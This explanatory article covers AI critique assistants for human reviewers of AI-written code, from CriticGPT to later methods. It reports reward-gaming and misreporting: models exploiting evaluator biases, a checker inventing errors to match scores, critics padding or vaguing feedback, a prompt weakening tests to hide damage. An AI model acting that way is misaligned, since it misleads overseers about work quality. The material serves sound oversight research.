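# AI critique assistants for people checking AI-generated work

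## What an AI critic does and why reviewers use one

An AI critique assistant, or critic, is a model that reads a piece of work and describes its flaws so that a person, the reviewer, can decide whether the work is good enough. The reviewer is responsible for that decision. The work usually comes from another model, called the author model. The best-known critic from research is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Software companies now run critics every day on the code changes their engineers submit.

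### A file check that lets the wrong files through

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced CriticGPT, gives an example in which GPT-4 had to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a folder called "/safedir". GPT-4's function converts the path into an absolute path, meaning one spelled out from the top of the file system. It then uses `startswith()` to test whether that path begins with "/safedir", and refuses the request if it does not. GPT-4 put a comment above the test describing it as a check that the file is within the safe directory.

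CriticGPT flagged the method in that line as insecure because users could get round it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". It recommended using the Python function `os.path.commonpath()` or some more robust method instead.

The objection is right. `startswith()` compares characters and ignores where a folder's name ends. The path "/safedir_old/payroll.txt" begins with "/safedir", so the function opens the file, even though "/safedir_old" is a separate folder. Symbolic links (symlinks), which point to a file or folder somewhere else, can also bypass the check. If a symlink is stored inside "/safedir", its path passes the test whatever it points to.

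The reviewer still has to confirm all this, and Python's *os.path* documentation covers most of what they need. The function builds its absolute path with `abspath()`, which tidies the path as text: it collapses any ".." (an instruction to go up one folder) but does not follow links. Another function, `realpath()`, does follow them. `commonpath()` finds the longest run of whole folder names that two paths share, so it can tell "/safedir_old" from "/safedir", but it does not follow links either. Working through four requests gives this:

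| Requested path | Where the file really is | Original check | `commonpath()` in its place | `realpath()` first, then `commonpath()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Inside | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Outside | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| /safedir_old/payroll.txt | Outside | Opens (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses |
| /safedir/link, pointing to /etc/passwd | Outside | Opens (wrong) | Opens (wrong) | Refuses |

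CriticGPT identified both security holes, but the one fix it spelled out closes only the first. A reviewer who just pasted in the suggested call would have left the function insecure. The reviewer would also need to know things that aren't in the code, such as whether a folder with a similar name exists on the machine and whether an outsider can create links inside the safe folder.

Both mistakes turned up in 2025 in a released file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, older versions could give access to unintended files when the path's prefix matched an allowed directory. Another entry, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), covers access to unintended files through symlinks within allowed directories.

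### More work than people can check

A careful programmer could have found the "/safedir" flaws without a critic. The case for using critics is that people now have far more code to check than in this example, and the remaining mistakes are getting harder to see.

Companies that build the author models report that the volume of code strains human review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that code output per Anthropic engineer grew 200% in a year. Review became a bottleneck, and customers told the company that many pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) were skimmed rather than read closely. Before Anthropic introduced its critic, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows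 thorough human oversight.

Survey evidence also suggests that review is a bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code reviewer and so has a commercial interest in the bottleneck finding. Anthropic also sells a critic, but it has internal data to support its similar claim.

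The difficulty of reviewing is a separate problem, and hiring more reviewers would not necessarily solve it. ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it improves, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives this as a reason the people who rate its answers have a harder job than before. The contractors in the CriticGPT study reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took around fifty minutes to review one fairly short answer. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that they sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as knowledge of a particular Python library.

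In everyday use, a wrong verdict lets faulty code go into service. If the verdict is used in training, it can also affect the code the model writes later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the author model's responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the author model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters regularly gave top marks to functions like the "/safedir" one, the reward model would learn to score prefix checks highly and the author model would learn to write more of them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model could learn to produce answers that look good to the evaluator but contain systematic flaws that exploit the evaluator's biases.

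Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of giving models reliable feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's developers, says the aim is to make sure people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

Critics are one proposed answer. As Saunders and colleagues state explicitly, this approach assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the original work. Their example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one, and the "/safedir" function is a case of this. Many programmers would never think of a sibling folder, but they could confirm the flaw in a minute or two once somebody mentioned it. The assumption is weaker for complaints that depend on obscure facts about a library, where confirming the bug may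 take as much expertise as finding it.

### How a critic differs from other checks

A critic describes the flaw in words, usually attached to the passage it concerns, whereas a grader returns only a score or a yes-or-no verdict. A score of three out of ten for the "/safedir" function would be justified, but the reviewer would have to work out the reason alone and would have no way to tell a good warning from a bad one.

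A model's ability to judge whether work contains a flaw can also differ from its ability to describe that flaw. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to do both. They found no clear trend of description catching up with judgement as models grew, which suggests that even large models have relevant knowledge that their critiques don't include. McAleese and colleagues found the opposite case. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug around 54% of the time.

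Self-correction also differs from critique, because the model returns a new answer. It might replace the faulty file check with a sound one, or fix one flaw and introduce another. Either way, the reviewer has to judge a new function without being told what was wrong with the old one. According to McAleese and colleagues, self-correction is meant to improve the model's output, while scalable oversight is meant to improve a person's ability to assess it.

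Automatic tests are another way to check code. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The file function would pass tests that covered only "/safedir/report.txt" and "/etc/passwd". A test with "/safedir_old" would expose the flaw every time, but someone has to think of it first, and a critic can suggest it. Because a critic's complaint about code is only a claim, it often makes sense to turn it into a test and run it to see what the code does. Newer critics can do part of this themselves. Trębacz and colleagues gave a reviewing model access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, and it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. For an essay or a legal argument, there may be no test to run, and the reviewer has to weigh the complaint by reading.

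The human reviewer still makes the final decision. Anthropic states that its code critic will not approve changes and leaves that to a human. This only protects anyone if the human does some checking of their own before approving.

### Right, wrong and silent critics

Suppose a critic reads the "/safedir" function and returns three complaints: a file in "/safedir_old" would pass the check, a path containing "../" would climb out of the safe folder, and the function can open files only for reading. The function has two serious flaws, and the critic found the one involving the sibling folder but missed the one involving the symlink.

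The "../" complaint describes a flaw that isn't there, because `abspath()` has already collapsed the ".." by the time the check runs. It sounds plausible because that trick defeats many careless file checks. This is a *spurious complaint*. For code, researchers also call it a hallucinated bug. The complaint about reading is a *nitpick*, which is true but too minor to be worth the reviewer's time, since nobody asked for a function that writes. CriticGPT made this complaint in its full critique of the function. It also warned about opening files without a specific mode, although the line in question specifies one. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstated the severity of the lesser issues.

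*Recall* is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. The imaginary critic reported one of two, so its recall is 50%. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real. Here it is two out of three if the nitpick counts as real, and one out of three if only flaws worth fixing count. Comparing two critics' precision therefore requires knowing which rule each developer used. McAleese and colleagues asked raters separately whether a critique contained a nitpick and whether it contained a "fake problem".

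Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an ordinary piece of work. Researchers often get around this by using *seeded errors*, which are flaws inserted on purpose, and checking whether a reviewer or critic finds them.

A *clean report* is a critic's output that names no serious flaw, whether or not one exists. If the critic had returned only its remark about reading, its report on the insecure function would have been clean. A reviewer who then approved the function, having missed the prefix flaw because the critic did not mention it, would have made an *omission error*. A reviewer makes a *commission error* by accepting a spurious complaint because the critic made it, such as by marking the function down for the "../" problem it does not have. OpenAI reports that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems.

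Both errors are forms of *over-reliance*, which means relying on the critic where it is wrong or silent and so doing worse than one would have alone. *Under-reliance* means disregarding the critic where it is right. For example, a reviewer who has just dismissed five nitpicks may well dismiss the sixth complaint too, even though it is the correct one about "/safedir_old".

Omission errors, where the critic misses a real flaw, are harder to guard against than spurious complaints. A reviewer can test a complaint and will usually discover if it is spurious. But when the critic reports no problems, the reviewer has no specific claim to test and can only check the report by reviewing the work as though the critic had never run.

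### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied these errors in settings such as aviation long before anyone built a language-model critic. They use *automation complacency* to mean checking an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants, and *automation bias* to mean giving an automated aid's advice, or its silence, too much weight in a decision.

In the standard review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors when the aid is imperfect. It also affects experts and teams, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot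 prevent it. A notice telling people to check the critic's output is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives a sense of how large the effect could be. In this experiment, participants prescribed drugs with or without software that alerted them to errors. Correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. They also acted on false alerts. Prescribing alerts are much simpler than written critiques, so these numbers should not apply directly to AI critics, but the tasks are similar. In both, a person makes the decision with an aid that is often right but sometimes misses an error.

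Someone reviewing AI-generated work can become complacent about both the model that wrote it and the critic that checks it. The author model's code is tidy and usually works, and the comment above the faulty file check describes what the reviewer hopes the line does. A critic can counter that complacency by pointing to the line. But companies install critics because reviewers have heavy loads and competing tasks, the same conditions that Parasuraman and Manzey associate with complacency. Over time, the reviewer may start to read the critique closely and only glance at the code. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for their own tool, because teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

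Unlike a cockpit alarm, an AI critic gives reasons for its complaints. These should make some of the false ones easier to reject, but they don't help reviewers find flaws the critic leaves out.

This affects how to judge a human-critic team, meaning a reviewer who works with a critic's output and is judged by the final review. Suppose a piece of work has ten flaws and the critic reports six. Working alone, the reviewer would find five: three of those six and two of the four that the critic misses. Given the critique, the reviewer accepts all six complaints and, because the list looks complete, finds none of the other four. The team finds six flaws instead of five, but it misses two that the reviewer would have found alone. If one of those two was the insecure file check, the higher total may not make up for missing it.

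## Training a critic to point out flaws

A general-purpose chatbot will criticise an answer when asked, even without special training, but training affects which flaws it reports and how many of them are real. Any training method needs a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. In 2022 researchers had people write critiques for a model to copy. By 2024 they had people rate critiques written by models, and since then they have increasingly scored critiques automatically. Each method also encourages some unwanted behaviour.

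### Copying critiques that people wrote

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on summaries that a model wrote in answer to questions about one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and its last line reveals that he is a character from the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the video game. The dataset had more than 6,000 of these questions and summaries, covering over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles.

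The researchers collected the data in rounds, because most of the tasks required a model's output. People first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. People then criticised that model's summaries, marked whether each one had any flaws, and wrote improved versions. After more training, people judged whether the new model's critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers trained a single model on all these tasks so that it could use what it learned from writing summaries when criticising them.

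The judgements of helpfulness let the model score its own critiques. The researchers asked it whether a critique was helpful, then divided the probability it gave to "Yes" by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" had a probability of 0.6 and "No" had 0.2, the score would be 0.75. They needed this score because the model always produced a critique on request, even for a perfect summary. A low score could identify a complaint that the model made only because it was asked for one.

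People found this critic's critiques helpful more often than those of general instruction-following models, but much less often than human critiques. Copying people also limits what a critic can learn. Saunders and colleagues note that their model was unlikely to write a critique that no human labeller would have written. If every labeller overlooks some kind of flaw, the training data has no examples of it, and the critic probably won't find it either. Such a critic can still remind one reviewer of things that other reviewers tend to notice.

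### Detecting a flaw without describing it

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know how much their critic left out. They had the author model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had flaws. For the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious they were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious critique. The detection-critique gap is the difference in quality between the answers the two methods pick. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting something its critiques don't mention.

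The model's own estimate did better than the critiques on summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse on six-digit addition and a reading comprehension test. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same size as the models grew.

It's unclear how much of the gap comes from flaws the model detects but doesn't report. A model might rate an answer as probably poor based on its writing style, without finding a specific flaw. The comparison also slightly favours the critiques, because a person throws out the invalid ones.

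In a later experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found a similar difficulty. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model's ratings in place of human ones.) The researchers trained a model to assess another model's solutions to problems with known answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a separate judge model of the correct verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and a judge can be hard to convince even with a good explanation. But a critic's job is closer to the second task, so training a model to give correct verdicts is probably not enough.

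### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF instead of imitation. Contractors compared model-written critiques of code. Most of the code contained bugs that the contractors had inserted.

A contractor took code written by ChatGPT and added a subtle bug, then wrote up the bug as if they had caught it in code review. For example, a contractor might replace `realpath()` with `abspath()` in a sound version of the "/safedir" function. The code would still look carefully written, but symlinks would now get past the check.

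Next, the contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples, so a bug that it caught twice still qualified. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably more subtle. Contractors tested much of the data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT.

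The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one from the contractor's own explanation of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or fake problems, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's.

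OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall ratings, then used it to train the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. CriticGPT started from the same model as ChatGPT but had less fine-tuning.

### Why OpenAI used seeded bugs

Critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code are hard for contractors to rate accurately, although collecting such ratings would have been simpler. The rater has to work out whether an obscure claim about a library is true and notice any serious problem the critique missed, and these are the tasks people need a critic's help with. Style can also sway the rating. Many ordinary answers have no severe flaw, so comparing critiques of them is a weak test of which critique is better at finding one.

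When code contains a seeded bug, raters can check whether a critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with each other much more often on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall for code with seeded bugs than for ordinary code that had received low ratings, where they often disagreed.

Seeded bugs also avoid the main limitation of imitation. Raters can reward a critique that describes a bug they would never have found alone, because they already know it's there.

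McAleese and colleagues tested this by training critics only on comparisons involving unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both seeded and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that lower agreement between raters produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 did the grading, using the same questions as the human evaluation, so this result is somewhat less reliable than those based on human ratings.

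The disadvantage is that people insert different bugs from the ones models write. In OpenAI's tests, the seeded bugs were more severe on average and harder to catch than the natural ones. More importantly, reinforcement learning taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the seeded bugs. Without its search procedure, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs.

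Part of that shortfall came from ChatGPT having had more training. When McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a more similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs. So training on seeded bugs carries over to natural ones, though imperfectly. The natural bugs in this test were ones an earlier rater had caught, so neither test set included natural errors that nobody had noticed, which are the errors a reviewer would most like a critic to find.

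McAleese and colleagues trained models of several sizes and measured how often they missed seeded bugs. Larger versions of ChatGPT missed fewer. By extending this trend, the researchers reached the paper's best-known estimate, that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT without search. (Pre-training is the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text.) They describe the extrapolation as naive, and it applies only to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on. The advantage on natural errors is probably smaller.

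The researchers suggested training models to insert the bugs, hoping these would look more like a model's own mistakes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) does something similar, but uses the bugs to train a model that fixes code rather than a critic. One of its prompts tells a model to remove chunks of code from a project and then delete or weaken some of the tests that would reveal the damage. This saves human labour but doesn't by itself make the bugs natural, since missing code isn't much like the "/safedir" mistake either.

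### Searching for a more complete critique

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended to make fewer complaints, but a larger share of them were right. OpenAI used a search procedure called *Force Sampling Beam Search* to get longer critiques without adding too many spurious complaints. The procedure generates many possible critiques and uses the reward model to choose one, without changing the critic itself.

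CriticGPT attaches each comment to a highlight, meaning a passage quoted from the answer. The search makes use of this format:

1. Add the marker that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score all four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the signal that ends each of these critiques, along with any final paragraph that contains no highlight. Add another opening marker, so that the critic has to find something else to comment on, and sample four continuations of each.
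4. Keep scoring, selecting and continuing until there have been four rounds.
5. Choose one critique from all those generated in any round.

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends two critiques in four ways, which gives eight. The total is therefore 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28 candidates.

To choose among them, the search calculates:

reward model score + (length bonus × number of highlights)

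Suppose one critique has a reward score of 1.0 and two highlights, while another has a score of 0.7 and four highlights. With a length bonus of 0.1 per highlight, the first critique scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the second scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. Changing the bonus makes the critic flag more or fewer problems without retraining, but the developer still has to choose its value.

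Forcing a model to keep finding problems seems likely to make it invent some. The reward model is meant to counter this, since it should give a lower score to a critique padded with weak complaints. The search also keeps short critiques from the early rounds as candidates, so it can return one of them if later additions made the critique worse. When McAleese and colleagues ran the same search with ChatGPT instead of CriticGPT, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. The search seems to need a critic that already makes fairly few false complaints.

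### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

CriticGPT's method needs a lot of skilled labour because someone has to insert and explain each bug, then compare several critiques. An option that needs less of this labour is to give the critique to the model that wrote the answer, have it revise the answer, and reward the critic if the revision is better.

For code, unit tests can check whether a revision is correct. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used such tests to train a critic on 18,820 programming problems. They first gave a model the test results while it wrote practice critiques, then trained it to write similar ones without the results. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the critic a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise.

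This stage uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as does much of the later work. GRPO samples several critiques of the same program, subtracts the group's average reward from each critique's reward, and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. If one critique out of four leads to a passing program, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the successful critique more likely and the other three less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

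The reinforcement learning stage greatly improved results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The author model solved 7.88% of these on its first attempt. When it revised its solutions using a critic trained only through the first stage, it fixed 3.52% of all solutions but broke 3.03%, more than a third of those that had been correct. Its success rate therefore rose only to 8.36%. With the critic trained by reinforcement learning, it fixed 4.73% and broke 0.85%, for a success rate of 11.76%. Three rounds of critique and revision raised this to 15.15%.

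Most work doesn't come with tests, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses preferences instead. An author model makes several revisions using each critique, and the critic's reward depends on how those revisions compare with the original answer. The method can therefore be used on essays and other open-ended work, but it relies on the judgement behind those preferences.

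But a critic can learn the wrong lesson from revisions. In *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues compared three reward formulas on school-level maths problems. Each formula depends on whether the answer was right before and after the revision:

| Answer before and after | Reward for a right revision | Reward for the change | Reward for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
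| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the first two formulas, the critic became too conservative. It kept right answers right but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. This makes some sense, since a critic that never suggests a change can't make a right answer wrong. With the third formula, the critic became too aggressive. It gains 1 for fixing a wrong answer and loses only 0.2 for breaking a right one, so it still gains overall if it breaks four right answers for each wrong one it fixes.

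Xi and colleagues traced both problems to the critic's verdicts. Each formula made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers, but worse at judging the other kind. They fixed this by first rewarding correct verdicts, then adding the reward for good revisions while keeping some of the reward for verdicts. With the resulting critic, revisions corrected more wrong answers and made fewer right answers wrong.

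Another problem is that an author model may improve its answer without using the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this on a writing benchmark in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. The author model's score rose by 0.97 points when it revised with no critique, by 1.01 with a generic critique, and by 0.55 with a critique written for a different piece of work. A reward based only on the final result would give the critic credit for some of these gains, and so could encourage vague advice that fits almost any work.

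The alternative was to have a judge model read the original answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the author model followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. A critic trained with this reward produced a gain of 2.78 points. Critics with the same starting point produced gains of 2.11 points when the reward was based only on the revision and 1.90 when it was based only on the critique. The critic rewarded only for its critiques had learned to write feedback that sounded good whether or not the author model could use it.

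*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a model that detects sarcasm. To discourage generic advice, it rewards the critic only for feedback that leads to an observable correction, and treats feedback with no visible effect as neutral. The drawback is that a true complaint earns nothing if the sarcasm model can't act on it, even though a human reviewer may need to see that complaint.

This points to a general weakness of training on revisions, at least for critics meant to assist people. The author model needs instructions on what to change, but a reviewer needs to know whether something is wrong and why. An instruction to replace `startswith()` with another function might produce a perfect revision without informing the reviewer about sibling folders. Kim and colleagues found that a critic's value depends on who uses its feedback. In one experiment, an author model gained 3.63 points from a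 critic trained to help it, but only 2.29 from a critic trained to help a different, smaller model. Switching from a model to a human reviewer is presumably a much bigger change.

### Checking the critic's own complaints

Another option is to reward the critic for reaching the right verdict, without using a revision. But the critic may reach that verdict for a bad reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek had this problem when training a model to check mathematical proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The checker listed the problems in a proof and then scored it: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Its reward was highest when its score matched an expert's. If the expert gave a proof 0.5, the checker could get full reward by inventing a minor error and also giving the proof 0.5.

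DeepSeek's solution was a second model, called a meta-verifier, that checks the checker. Experts rated how accurate and well justified the checker's analyses were, and the company trained the meta-verifier to give similar ratings. It assesses whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward multiplies three numbers together:

reward = format × score accuracy × meta-verifier's rating

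The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Because the reward is the product of its terms, an analysis with the right score but a meta-verifier rating of 0 now gets no reward. The average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate.

The meta-verifier that produced these quality figures also supplied part of the reward, so some of the improvement could come from the checker learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced human labelling with an automatic process that relied on repeated checks of this kind, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses the same approach to discourage invented justifications in models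 that check images.

Models often reach the right verdict for bad reasons in other areas too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that compare two responses, criticise both and pick the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. Some of these critiques were false, and others were nitpicks that missed the main problem. With only two options, a model can often pick the right one by luck or for a superficial reason.

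Wang and colleagues also found that a general-purpose model isn't necessarily good at spotting flawed critiques. On a small set of 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those in a critique written by a person. Human critiques are expensive, so they trained another model to predict the result of this comparison where no human critique existed. This model became less accurate as the critic changed during training, unless they kept updating it alongside the critic.

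One way to check a complaint about code is to repair the flaw it describes. *CIVER* (2026) relies on the idea that a targeted repair should remove the claimed defect while changing little else. It trains a model to change its estimate of whether a complaint is valid after such a repair, but not after irrelevant edits. In the "/safedir" function, replacing the prefix check with a sound one should affect the estimate for the complaint about sibling folders, but renaming the variables should not. The complaint about "../" is spurious, so there is no defect for a repair to remove.

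These checks help with precision more than recall. If a proof has two fatal errors and the critic reports only one, it can still receive full reward from DeepSeek's formula, because the score of 0 it gave the proof is correct and the error it reported is real.

Rewarding recall directly brings back the problem of long lists. *Sphinx* (2026), a system for reviewing code changes, turns a reference review into a checklist and rewards the critic for covering its items. Longer comments tend to cover more items whether or not they're better, so *Sphinx* reduces the reward for excessive length. Wang and colleagues found that the model tended to game the reward when it was based on recall alone, so they used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision. Both methods depend on a reference written in advance. If the critic finds a real flaw that isn't in the reference, it gets no credit, and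 an F1 score may count the finding as a mistake.

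## Choosing how readily the critic complains

Training affects which flaws a critic can detect, but developers still have to choose how confident it must be before it reports one. They can set this threshold with a number, such as the length bonus in CriticGPT's search procedure, or with an instruction in the prompt. Reporting too little lets real flaws through, while reporting too much wastes reviewers' time and may lead them to stop reading the critiques.

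### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

Suppose a critic has five possible complaints about a program, and their chances of being real are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If it reports only the first two, the reviewer can expect 1.6 real flaws and 0.4 spurious ones. If it reports all five, the reviewer can expect 2.5 of each. The last three complaints add 0.9 real flaws and 2.1 spurious ones. Recall therefore rises while precision falls from 80% to 50%, even though the critic ranks its complaints perfectly.

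McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT's critiques were more likely to catch a given bug when they made more claims, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

The researchers measured the trade-off by trying four values of the length bonus, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlighted passages. Contractors' ratings showed that as the critiques became more comprehensive, they also contained more spurious claims. Most of the paper's results for CriticGPT use the setting with four highlights, but McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting is best for collecting training data. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole RLHF data collection at each setting, which was too expensive.

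A similar trade-off appeared in reviews of whole code changes. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tested models on 174 real pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. In a single pass, GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs and made 5.11 useful comments for every useless one. When the researchers had it go back and look for bugs it had missed, it found 33%, but the ratio fell to 1.95. The smaller GPT-5-mini went from 18% to 28%, and its ratio fell from 2.89 to 0.91, so just over half of its comments were useless.

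The same team got a different result later in the year. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), having a model criticise and revise its own review raised both the share of known bugs it found and the share of its comments that were useful. This held for all four models tested, although GPT-5.2's gain in bugs found was small enough to be due to chance. The newer study used three judge models instead of one, which may explain some of the difference. Still, it suggests that extra work on a review doesn't have to make it noisier. A better critic can improve on both measures, while changing only how readily a critic complains trades one against the other.

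### Spurious complaints in CriticGPT's own samples

McAleese and colleagues published several of CriticGPT's critiques, including one with two specific complaints about a person's code for encrypting and decrypting a string. They note that at least one of the complaints describes a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which.

One complaint was about the name the code uses to import its encryption library, pycryptodome. CriticGPT claimed that the library's preferred name is `Cryptodome`, and that using `Crypto` risks a clash with pycrypto, an outdated and insecure library. This is probably the hallucinated bug, because the pycryptodome package installs itself as `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` is the name used by a separate version of the package. The complaint is convincing partly because pycryptodome and pycrypto do clash if someone installs both.

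The other complaint correctly said that the code ignores the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the encrypted message. The encryption function throws the tag away, and the decryption function never checks one. But both complaints are about security and sound equally confident, so a reviewer would need to know how a particular Python library is packaged to tell which one is right.

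In a critique of another person's solution to the same task, CriticGPT objected that the code had no error handling for a message that wasn't a string. The task specified that the input would be a string, so the critic had added a requirement. CriticGPT also correctly pointed out that the decryption function returned raw bytes instead of text.

Overstatement is a milder problem. CriticGPT's "/safedir" critique also included a warning that printing an error message could expose the program's internal workings. That might matter on a public server, but it doesn't let anyone open a forbidden file. The critique ended with "these issues must be addressed" and didn't distinguish the error message from the security holes, so a reviewer in a hurry could easily fix the error message first.

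### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's later code reviewer used an explicit rule for this choice. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to make comments with the highest value on this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the complaint is real, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it isn't. The reviewer bears the cost of checking either way, so the cost of a false alarm includes only further damage, such as time spent on an unnecessary fix.

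The costs can all be in minutes. Suppose a complaint has a 60% chance of being real, a real flaw would cost 120 minutes if it got through, checking takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The value is:

0.6 × 120 − 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 56 minutes

The comment is well worth making. With the same figures, it would break even at a probability of about 0.19, so the critic should report such flaws even when they probably aren't there. But even a complaint that is certainly true can have negative value. If it saves 5 minutes and takes 10 to check, the reviewer loses 5 minutes. For example, Trębacz and colleagues suggest that a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook may not be worth pointing out.

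The cost of checking depends partly on how well the critic explains itself. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industry study, looked at warnings from static analysers, which are programs that scan code for likely bugs without running it. Explanations from a language model cut the average time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. With a false alarm still costing 15 minutes, the break-even probabilities are:

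| Cost of missing a real flaw | Break-even if checking takes 10 minutes | Break-even if checking takes 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Never worth reporting | 90% |
| 20 minutes | 71% | 51% |
| 120 minutes | 19% | 13% |
| 2,000 minutes | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Using a single confidence threshold for every complaint would be a mistake. A 5% chance of a serious security hole is worth a reviewer's attention, while a 60% chance of a small inefficiency may not be. Clear explanations help most with smaller flaws, where checking the complaint is a large part of the total effort.

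In practice, the developer has to estimate all of these numbers. The probability is especially hard to estimate because it depends on both how common flaws are in the work and how good the critic is.

### What happens when errors are rare

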